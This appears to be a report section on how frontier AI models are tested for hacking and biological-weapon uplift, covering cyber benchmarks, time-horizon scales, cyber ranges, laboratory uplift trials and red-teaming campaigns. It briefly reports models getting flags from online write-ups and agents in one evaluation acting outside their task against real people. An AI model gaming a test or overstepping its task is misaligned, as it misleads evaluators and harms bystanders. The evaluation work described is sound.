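Automatic checking makes it easy to test a model without a human attacker. In an earlier trial, RAND had found that AI help gave people no statistically significant advantage on hacking tasks, and that they almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then tested AI agents, which solved each capture-the-flag challenge in under an hour (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). An assessor who had studied only people with AI assistants would have badly underestimated the danger.

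A model can obtain a flag without solving the challenge. CAISI found a few runs in which models had looked up the solution in an online write-up, so someone has to read the record of a run before crediting the model with skill. Many tests also don't measure how easily an attack would be detected, so an attack that would set off every alarm gets the same score as one that would go unnoticed.

Experts are most useful when a model completes only part of an attack. *FrontierCyber* describes how Irregular, a private testing company, marks models' attacks on real systems. Programs confirm complete successes, and experts review the other runs to see, for example, whether the model found a genuine flaw but failed to use it. An AI grader helps, but Irregular calibrates it against the experts' marks.

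On a live network, people may have to check even the successes that an AI agent reports. Lin, Jones and colleagues compared ten security professionals with several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent found nine valid flaws and came second overall, but nearly one in five of its reports was wrong. Amazon evaluated one of its models with both automated tests of knowledge and puzzle-solving and expert red teams in realistic environments, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026).

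### How professionals' working time becomes a scale

A model's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks were, so security researchers often measure difficulty by how long a skilled person needs. *Cybench* (2024) did this with 40 professional-level puzzles. The hardest had taken a human team 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the models tested solved only puzzles that had taken people up to 11 minutes.

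METR developed a way to turn such times into a single number for each model. Researchers time professionals on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates a task's length to the model's chance of success. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on three-hour tasks, and its odds of success double whenever the task is half as long:

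| Time a professional needs | Model's odds of success | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 90 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 45 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |

This model has a time horizon of three hours at 50 per cent reliability but 45 minutes at 80 per cent, so two organisations could publish different figures without disagreeing about the model. Neither figure is the time the model takes, which may be a few minutes.

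Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, published one of the larger studies of this kind in 2026, with ten professional security experts taking part. Clark's *Import AI 452* reports that the researchers used seven existing benchmarks and built a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates that the experts helped to calibrate. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a professional 3.1 and 3.2 hours, respectively. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the task length at which models succeed half the time had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. Timing every new task even once would have required each expert to complete about 29 of them, so many of the times are probably estimates.

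The results also depend heavily on method. Lyptus grew out of a project by Sean Peters, according to his *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Peters (2025) recalls in *extending cyber task horizons* that he put the best models' horizon at six minutes in June 2025. A rise from six minutes to 3.2 hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, would mean five doublings in eight months, more than three times as fast as the trend in the Lyptus study. Most of the rise therefore probably reflects changes in the tasks and the set-up. In the earlier work, for instance, each model had a single attempt.

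UK AISI uses the stricter standard of 80 per cent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. The institute also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, the institute estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months.

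The institute could then no longer tell at what task length two models would start to fail. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

Extending the scale to longer tasks is expensive because experts have to complete each task to time it. Having five professionals each spend 40 hours on one new task would take 200 hours. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a notice from a Stanford project, offers expert hackers $2,000 for about ten hours. At that rate, timing a single task would cost about $40,000.

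A task's length is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. GPT-5.5 did almost perfectly on the institute's longest tasks but passed only 71.4 per cent of the time on those the institute rated "expert-level", according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A model doesn't get tired, so a long task made up of routine steps may be easier for it than a short one that depends on a single unusual idea.

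### Which tests have models outgrown?

A test is "saturated" when the best models score so highly that their results no longer show which is better. The leading score on Cybench rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, says his company had concluded by the end of 2025 that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless" (Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026)). "Useless" is too strong, since an old test can still compare weaker models or show that a new version has lost an ability.

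ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. In July 2026 the best models reached the most serious stage on 20 of the 41, on average. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100 per cent on the benchmark, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, but the newer ones may also be harder, so the gap doesn't show how much of the perfect score came from memory.

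Cyber ranges lasted somewhat longer. UK AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a small company's network with about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used this range to assess Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. By then, four other models had finished it at least once.

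The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if it had already been given access. They did not extend this conclusion to well-run companies, because the range had no active defenders and its designers had planted a route for the attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further on UK AISI's first two ranges as testers let them use more computing, with no sign of levelling off. A failed attempt with little computing is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

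UK AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route. The institute needed five months to design, build and secure it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models solved it in every run they completed, with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

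| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Success rates on the range already can't separate the two stronger models, though their times and costs still can. Constantin reports that the institute thinks these results support OpenAI's own judgement that the two models have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. The range therefore provided useful evidence for a risk decision, even though models solved it the first time the institute tested them on it.

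### What do experts build now?

Designers have responded by making tests more like real attacks. FrontierCyber sets models to work on current phones, databases and other products, with their normal defences wherever possible. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's experts had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty:

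| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so the predictions were a poor guide to what models find difficult. Difficulty is harder to predict with real systems because an expert who plants a flaw knows roughly how hard it is to find, but nobody knows this about an undiscovered flaw. Irregular expects such errors, so it revises its difficulty ratings after the runs and draws conclusions from the whole set. It found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The same model scored 100 per cent in two of the three areas of an older Irregular test.

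UK AISI also planned to add active defenders to its ranges. Axios reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models.

Unlike biologists who mark written answers, security experts also have to keep the models from acting outside the test. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted outside their task against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk tests, tightened its controls with help from the NCSC, and resumed most evaluations at the start of October.

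### The market for security experts

Employers can check a hacker's skill more easily than a virologist's. Capture-the-flag contests rank entrants by what they can do, and a record of reported flaws is public evidence of past work. When The Alan Turing Institute advertised for an offensive security researcher in June 2026, it accepted practical experience or certificates in place of a degree. It counted contest results and reported flaws as research output, alongside publications. It welcomed deep knowledge of machine learning but did not require it.

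Government rules can undo this advantage. CAISI's senior cyber offence specialist needed a degree in computer science, or another degree with substantial mathematics, statistics and computing. The job also called for a TS/SCI clearance and at least a year of advanced experience in areas such as vulnerability analysis, exploit development or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). A self-taught hacker without a degree would not have qualified, however skilled. For a separate opening on its agent security team, CAISI judged candidates on experience alone, and the advertisement mentioned no clearance.

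The work can often be done remotely, since experts can build a puzzle or review a run on a server in another country. Much of it is also short-term. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* offered professionals brief paid work on tasks that matched their skills, and Trinity wants to study how expert hackers plan and recover from dead ends. Government posts are less flexible. CAISSI expects staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, while the Turing wanted its researcher in the office at least four days a month.

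Employers recruiting cybersecurity experts for AI risk assessment face more competition than those looking for virologists. Security firms hire these experts to simulate attacks on banks and hospitals, software companies pay them bounties for finding flaws in their products, and intelligence agencies let them legally do hacking that would otherwise be a crime. Many of the firms that could supply evaluators are also building their own AI products.

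The American cyber defence agency CISA is also recruiting again, after losing about a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025. In spring 2026 it told employees that it planned to hire more than 300 people (Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*). The cuts may have made some experienced people available to evaluators, but CISA will now be recruiting from the same pool.

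Models can already solve most ordinary security puzzles, so experts who write such puzzles add little. As models improve, demand will probably shift to experts who can build realistic networks that the best models fail to break into, which few hackers have ever had to do.

### Why security experts can publish and biologists often can't

Security researchers usually practice coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the software's maker, wait for the maker to release a fix, and then publish the details. Many set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that the maker can't ignore them indefinitely.

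Evaluators need this practice because their tests now uncover new flaws. GPT-6 Astra found several in widely used software and mobile systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular is reporting them to the makers and has described them only in general terms, since some may still exist in systems people use.

Disclosing a flaw also makes tests based on it less useful. Later models may have been trained on the published details, and the challenge may have no solution once the maker fixes the flaw. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of FrontierCyber and at the same time. By contrast, a biology question can remain valid for years if its writers keep it secret.

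Coordinated disclosure works because software has a maker who can fix it and send the fix to millions of machines within days. If a scientist discovered a new weakness in people's defences against a virus, nobody could fix it that way. A vaccine might help, but it would take months at best to develop, and health workers would have to give it to people one at a time. The finding could help an attacker throughout that period, and the scientist could not name a date after which it would be safe to publish. The team that redesigned toxins to test DNA screening could use coordinated disclosure, however, because the weakness it found was in the screening software.

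Software fixes are imperfect because some hospitals and factories run machines for years without updating them, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. But disclosure lets defenders benefit from a model's dangerous abilities, because a model that finds flaws for an attacker can find them for the software's maker first. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says developers must weigh this benefit when they manage cyber risks.

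A model's own hacking ability is harder to fix than the flaws it finds. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, when Moonshot was planning to release the weights by 27 July. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. Moonshot could still add safeguards to the version on its own servers, but neither the company nor a government can update copies that other people have downloaded.

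## What do trials with human participants require, and what have they found?

In the largest laboratory uplift trial so far, novices given mid-2025 AI models were no more likely to complete a difficult sequence of biology tasks than novices with only the internet. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Trials using only written tasks have found anything from a large gain to none.

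### Choosing a safe task that is hard enough

A laboratory trial needs a harmless stand-in task. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory and list what such a task needs, with the most important requirement first:

1. It is safe, even if participants make any of the likely mistakes.
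2. Few people, if any, can complete it without a model. Otherwise a model has no room to help.
3. It resembles a step in the threat model and uses equipment that the attacker would have.
4. It has separate segments, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next.
5. Instruments can measure success, so that little depends on an observer's opinion.

Domain experts are needed to meet the safety requirement, because an engineer would not know which harmless materials become dangerous when a beginner mixes them. They also have to judge whether the task resembles the real procedure. The difficulty requirement has an upper limit, because a trial cannot detect a model's help if the task is so hard that people fail even with a good model.

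Active Site, the nonprofit behind the largest trial, chose five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues describe them in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured an amount of RNA. The tasks used unrelated materials, so nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous.

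Experts also have to decide what counts as success. For the cell task, participants had to grow cells through three rounds, with at least 85 per cent of them alive in each of the last two. Keeping more than 70 per cent alive for one round counted as a "milestone". Such standards are hard to set in advance. On the second day, the team added an easier standard for measuring liquids because few participants were passing. After the trial, it cut the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original figure because participants had received too little DNA to produce that much. It based the new figure on what its own staff could achieve. It did this before learning who had used a model, so it could not have chosen a figure to favour one group.

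### Supervising the laboratory and grading the results

The 153 participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 sessions of four hours each between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Staff trained them in safety but gave no technical help, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

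Every participant had four hours of training in using AI models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 could use only the internet, with firewalls blocking AI tools.

Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples, labelled them with codes and mixed samples from different groups before handing them over. Instruments then counted living cells or measured DNA. Hong and colleagues also had three outsiders, who did not know which group each participant was in, decide from attendance records and completion times who had taken part fully.

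An ethics board approved the trial, and a biosafety committee was also involved. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design and authorised publication after considering the risks. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The team publicly registered its main analysis in advance, which would have made it hard to hide an unwelcome result by changing the question.

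### What happened in the Active Site trial

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

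The gap in cell growing among all participants was not quite statistically significant. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favour 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with the usual cut-off of 5 per cent. The figure for regular attenders was 2.5 per cent, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers tested four tasks without adjusting for the extra chances of a fluke. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average.

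Models seem to have helped people start tasks and make progress, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17 steps but describes the same positive trend. The steps are not independent evidence, however, because a group that gets more people past an early step will tend to be ahead at later ones too.

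The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. The analysis deserves less weight than the test they had registered, because they designed it after seeing how few people had finished.

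### Why so few completions leave the result open

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks. If so, 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Only nine people in total completed the tasks, and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

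According to their later calculations, if models doubled the odds of finishing, the completion rate would rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and a trial of this size would detect the rise only 36 per cent of the time. If models tripled the odds, the rate would reach about 17 per cent, and the trial would still miss the effect about one time in four. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does little to rule out smaller gains, which could still matter if many people tried to misuse a model.

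The result surprised experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), who had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group to finish. The trial's main result was inconclusive, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high.

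### Was practical skill the obstacle, or bad advice?

The trial appears to support the view that the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Participants with and without access to AI models both named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

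Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a different explanation for many of the failures. Their team from SecureBio and RAND reread the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Before any laboratory work on that task, participants had to select the right pieces of DNA from a collection and choose a method for joining them, all of which a computer can do. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right pieces, but many had also requested several wrong ones and then used those.

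| Stage of the DNA task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded, compared with 21 per cent of the 56 in the original count. The other 17 failed, so practical skill mattered too. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at the practical work.

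The cell task results also cast doubt on how well inexperience protects against misuse. Scientists traditionally learn to grow cells from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without an AI model managed it in eight weeks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals should not rely on inexperience to stop an attacker. The Active Site trial supports their argument for growing cells, but much less for the full sequence, which about 94 per cent of participants did not complete.

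Some participants may also have used the models badly. In the model group, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

### The pilot trial at Los Alamos

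The trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues was much smaller. Ten employees of the laboratory with no experience of biology experiments spent about three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one person without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

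The paper reports that after a second attempt, four of the five participants with the model had succeeded, as had three of the five in the internet group, who worked without it. But its account of the second attempts mentions only one additional success in the internet group, which would bring that group's total to two. The researchers also had an expert help anyone who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word a question to the model. This let more people try the later steps but makes the comparison between the groups hard to interpret.

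The pilot was more useful for showing where a model fails to help a beginner. While preparing the trial, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, and it repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should focus on describing how people succeed or fail, because the trials will rarely be large enough for statistical tests. Such descriptions can help a developer design safeguards. They are less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because that depends on the size of the effect.

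### Novices gain far more on written tasks

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, sometimes with a model and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, each typically did one longer task, either with or without models.

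The study's fourfold gain in accuracy (4.16, with a 95 per cent range of 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half-fold, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

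Novices with models also beat the experts on a third test but not on a fourth, about molecular biology, where they scored 25.3 per cent and the experts 32.5. On most tests, models alone did better than novices with models. They scored 49.2 per cent on the molecular biology test, so novices must often have rejected a correct answer or changed it to a wrong one.

Models gave no measurable help with a long virology task. Every participant had received the scientific paper explaining the method, so those without a model already had the most important information. This suggests that much of the gain elsewhere came from finding and selecting knowledge, which models do well. The study has weaknesses, since its written test results depend on only ten people and some participants had tested models before.

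This study and the Active Site trial used largely the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so progress in AI cannot explain why novices gained a lot on written questions but little in the laboratory. The difference in tasks is a likelier reason. For a written question, the model only has to supply the right answer, but in a laboratory the novice must also recognise that the answer is right and carry it out, often over several days. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) announces a project to study how closely test scores match real laboratory ability.

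### Trials in which people plan an attack

Other trials ask participants to write a plan for a simulated attack, which experts then grade. Two early trials, now mainly of historical interest, found no significant advantage from access to AI. RAND's trial involved 15 teams and the models of summer 2023, and OpenAI published its trial in January 2024.

Amazon's trial with Nemesys Insights was far larger. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to find 527 participants, most of whom had a little relevant education. Some wrote a plan with a pre-release Amazon model from the start, some wrote one without it, and others wrote a plan on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.

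The researchers recognised "material uplift" only if the model improved both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount that was at least a tenth of the grading scale. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then trained the model to address the problem and updated its filters, and a repeat test found no material uplift. In biology, experts rated 19 per cent of the plans made with the model as containing expert-level instruction, but overall the plans made with the model were not materially better than those made without it.

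Some of the improvement in revised plans may have come from extra time rather than from the model, because people who revised a plan with the model had a second day to think about it and nobody revised a plan without the model. Requiring new plans to improve as well reduces this problem, because the groups writing new plans had the same amount of time.

### Developers' trials on recent models

Anthropic ran its own trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, novices who used the models did notably better on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, and this result contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Earlier trials of this kind sometimes had only eight to ten participants. Anthropic's 2026 exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 had 32 participants but no comparison group.

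Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights, tested its Beam model shortly before releasing it in late 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education and no education beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have already reconstructed. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten could use only the downloadable model Kimi K3. None of them did any laboratory work.

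To grade the plans, two outside specialists in influenza research and Nemesys Insights' own experts chose 14 indicators of a workable plan and weighted each by importance. They left out several key indicators because a complete list would have been an information hazard. The indicators made up 80 per cent of the score, and the other 20 per cent depended on how far the plan progressed through the necessary stages in order. One expert graded every plan.

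| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Plans that scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's total points. Without this person, the group's mean would be about 1.1. The difference between the models is therefore not statistically significant, as Reflection acknowledges.

Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither model offers novices material help with biological weapons, which the trial cannot support. It had no internet-only group, so it did not measure uplift over what people can already do. The low scores could mean that the models were little help, or that five hours was too short for such inexperienced participants. The median also understates the importance of the one high score, because an attack needs only one capable attacker. The trial can support the narrower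 claim that Beam did not obviously help novices more than a model they could already download.

### Comparing the trials

| Trial | Participants | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | Summer 2023 | Written attack plan | No significant difference |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | Laboratory, about three days | 3 of 5 with the model and 1 of 5 without, on the first attempt |
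| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mid-2025 | Written and programming tasks | Accuracy up from about 5% to 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Laboratory, eight weeks | No significant difference in completion |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with a little training | Pre-release Amazon model | Written attack plan | Material uplift for radiological plans only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 novices | Late 2026 | Written plan, five hours | Nearly all scored zero with either model |

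Participants gained the most on written questions with definite answers. Gains on plans and laboratory work were smaller or less certain, probably because these tasks require people to combine many pieces of advice. The trials in the table don't allow a clean comparison of older and newer models, since no two used the same task with models of different dates. None of them tested experts, who might gain more than novices.

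### Would late-2026 models do better?

The effect is probably larger now. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they answer badly worded questions much better. Beginners ask many such questions, so the improvement should help them most. Models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have also risen considerably since 2025.

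These improvements do not show how much better a novice would now do in the laboratory. A model that chooses the right DNA removes one cause of failure, but the participant still has to avoid contaminating the sample. Developers are trying to test the messier parts of laboratory work directly. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data, since tests based on published figures may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. No such test has a beginner do the physical work, so only a new laboratory trial could measure how much novices would improve.

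### Can trials keep pace with new models?

Developers launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out seven weeks apart, less time than the laboratory sessions alone took. Preparation took much longer. According to METR (2026), one of whose researchers was a senior author of the trial, it occupied four people for more than a year and cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Some written biology tests cost a comparable amount. METR puts the Virology Capabilities Test at $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. But a written test can be rerun on each new model for very little.

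METR considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, especially people who can organise such a large operation. It proposes laboratory trials about every six months, with quick written tests for each model released in between, and the trials would show whether those tests were still a reasonable guide. Most of the costs are fixed, so a trial could include several models at once, but each additional model would need enough participants of its own. If completion rates were as low as in 2025, each group would need roughly 440 people for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Choosing somewhat easier tasks, or measuring progress step by step, would be much cheaper than recruiting that many.

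Running a trial every six months also works only if the developer can act on a bad result. Anthropic or OpenAI could tighten a model's filters, but Reflection cannot do this for downloaded copies of Beam, so trials of downloadable models have to come before release. METR recommends that developers prepare safeguards in advance in any case, because good filters can take months to build.

Trials with experts will be even harder to run, because organizers must recruit whole teams of specialists, define success for research that nobody has done before, and oversee work that may itself be dangerous. METR wants pilot studies to begin now. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns whether a model can replace rare weapons expertise. A trial to test this would need to recruit some of the same few experts whom developers already want as red-teamers and graders.

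## How well do domain experts and machine-learning teams work together?

There is little direct evidence of how well domain experts and machine-learning teams work together. Nobody appears to have given differently organised teams the same model and the same question and compared what they found, so most of the evidence comes from practitioners' own reports. These suggest that domain experts catch errors that engineers miss, but that experts can disagree sharply with one another and have been poor at predicting what models can do. It is much harder to tell from these reports how often the collaboration fails, because organisations have little reason to publish their worst cases.

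### Three arrangements

| | Experts on the same team (UK AISI) | Experts who join for a campaign (OpenAI's external red-teaming) | Whole assessments by an outside organisation (SecureBio, METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | Experts and engineers together | OpenAI's staff at first; experts can then refine or widen it | The outside organisation, within terms agreed with the developer |
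| Who can use the model? | The team, which gets several models before release | Each tester, on the version OpenAI chooses | The outside organisation's staff, often for only a few weeks |
| Who writes the conclusion? | The team, for government and developers | OpenAI, from the testers' records | The outside organisation, though the developer may comment or edit |

UK AISI's chemical and biological team includes machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists and policy specialists, according to the institute's advert for a virologist. The virologist would help choose what to test, develop scoring rubrics and explain the results to senior officials. A second advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, is for a machine-learning specialist who would check whether a model's good results on a computer hold up in experiments, and who must know enough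 biology to judge whether a test is scientifically valid.

The AI Security Institute also wanted someone to work between its scientists and engineers. Its *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* would turn "we should probably look into X" into a research plan with milestones, and recommend which work to stop. Working side by side is apparently not enough for scientists and engineers to arrive at a testable question. But these adverts only describe what the institute wants, so they don't show how well the team works.

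In OpenAI's campaigns, the experts have less control. They probe the model and record what they find, then OpenAI decides what the findings mean and what to publish. If someone misreads an expert's notes, the expert may not be there to object.

An outside organisation can keep its biologists and engineers working together throughout an evaluation, as SecureBio did when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. That team is still separate from the people who trained the model. If the model gives a strangely poor answer, the team may have to ask the developer whether the cause is the model itself or the version the team received. The division of labour was similar in METR's unpaid evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which used five tasks to assess two claims about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

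### How the design of a campaign limits what experts find

OpenAI's white paper (Ahmad et al., November 2024) gives the fullest public account of how to organise a red-teaming campaign. Some details may have changed since then, but OpenAI still used targeted red-teaming in biology and cybersecurity for GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

The company first chooses the testers. Its staff set the initial priorities because they have seen early results and know what abilities to expect. For the image generator DALL-E 3, for example, they looked for experience with misinformation and bias, not the scientific knowledge they had wanted for GPT-4. The choice of testers matters because a panel of virologists may never test for a problem that a specialist in industrial production would check first.

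The company then decides which version of the model the testers will use. Ahmad and colleagues describe four possibilities:

| Version | What experts can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early version without safeguards | Emerging abilities, in time to influence later training | The model's full ability, and how well the final safeguards work |
| Unreleased version with some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses, and what later training has added | How safe the finished product will be |
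| Unreleased version with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether outside filters also work | Monitoring and enforcement that begin only after release |
| Released product | How everything works together for real users | The chance to fix a problem before users find it |

Experts who test an early version that has no safeguards may underestimate how dangerous the model could be if the developer has not yet trained it to be a useful assistant. Such a version is harder to use and usually gives less help than the finished model.

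Instructions to testers can be open-ended or can specify the subjects, the threat models and the form of the report. Specific instructions make it easier to compare testers, but a tester told to check one procedure will probably report only on that procedure. Open-ended instructions are better for finding unexpected risks, but two testers may examine such different things that their ratings are hard to compare.

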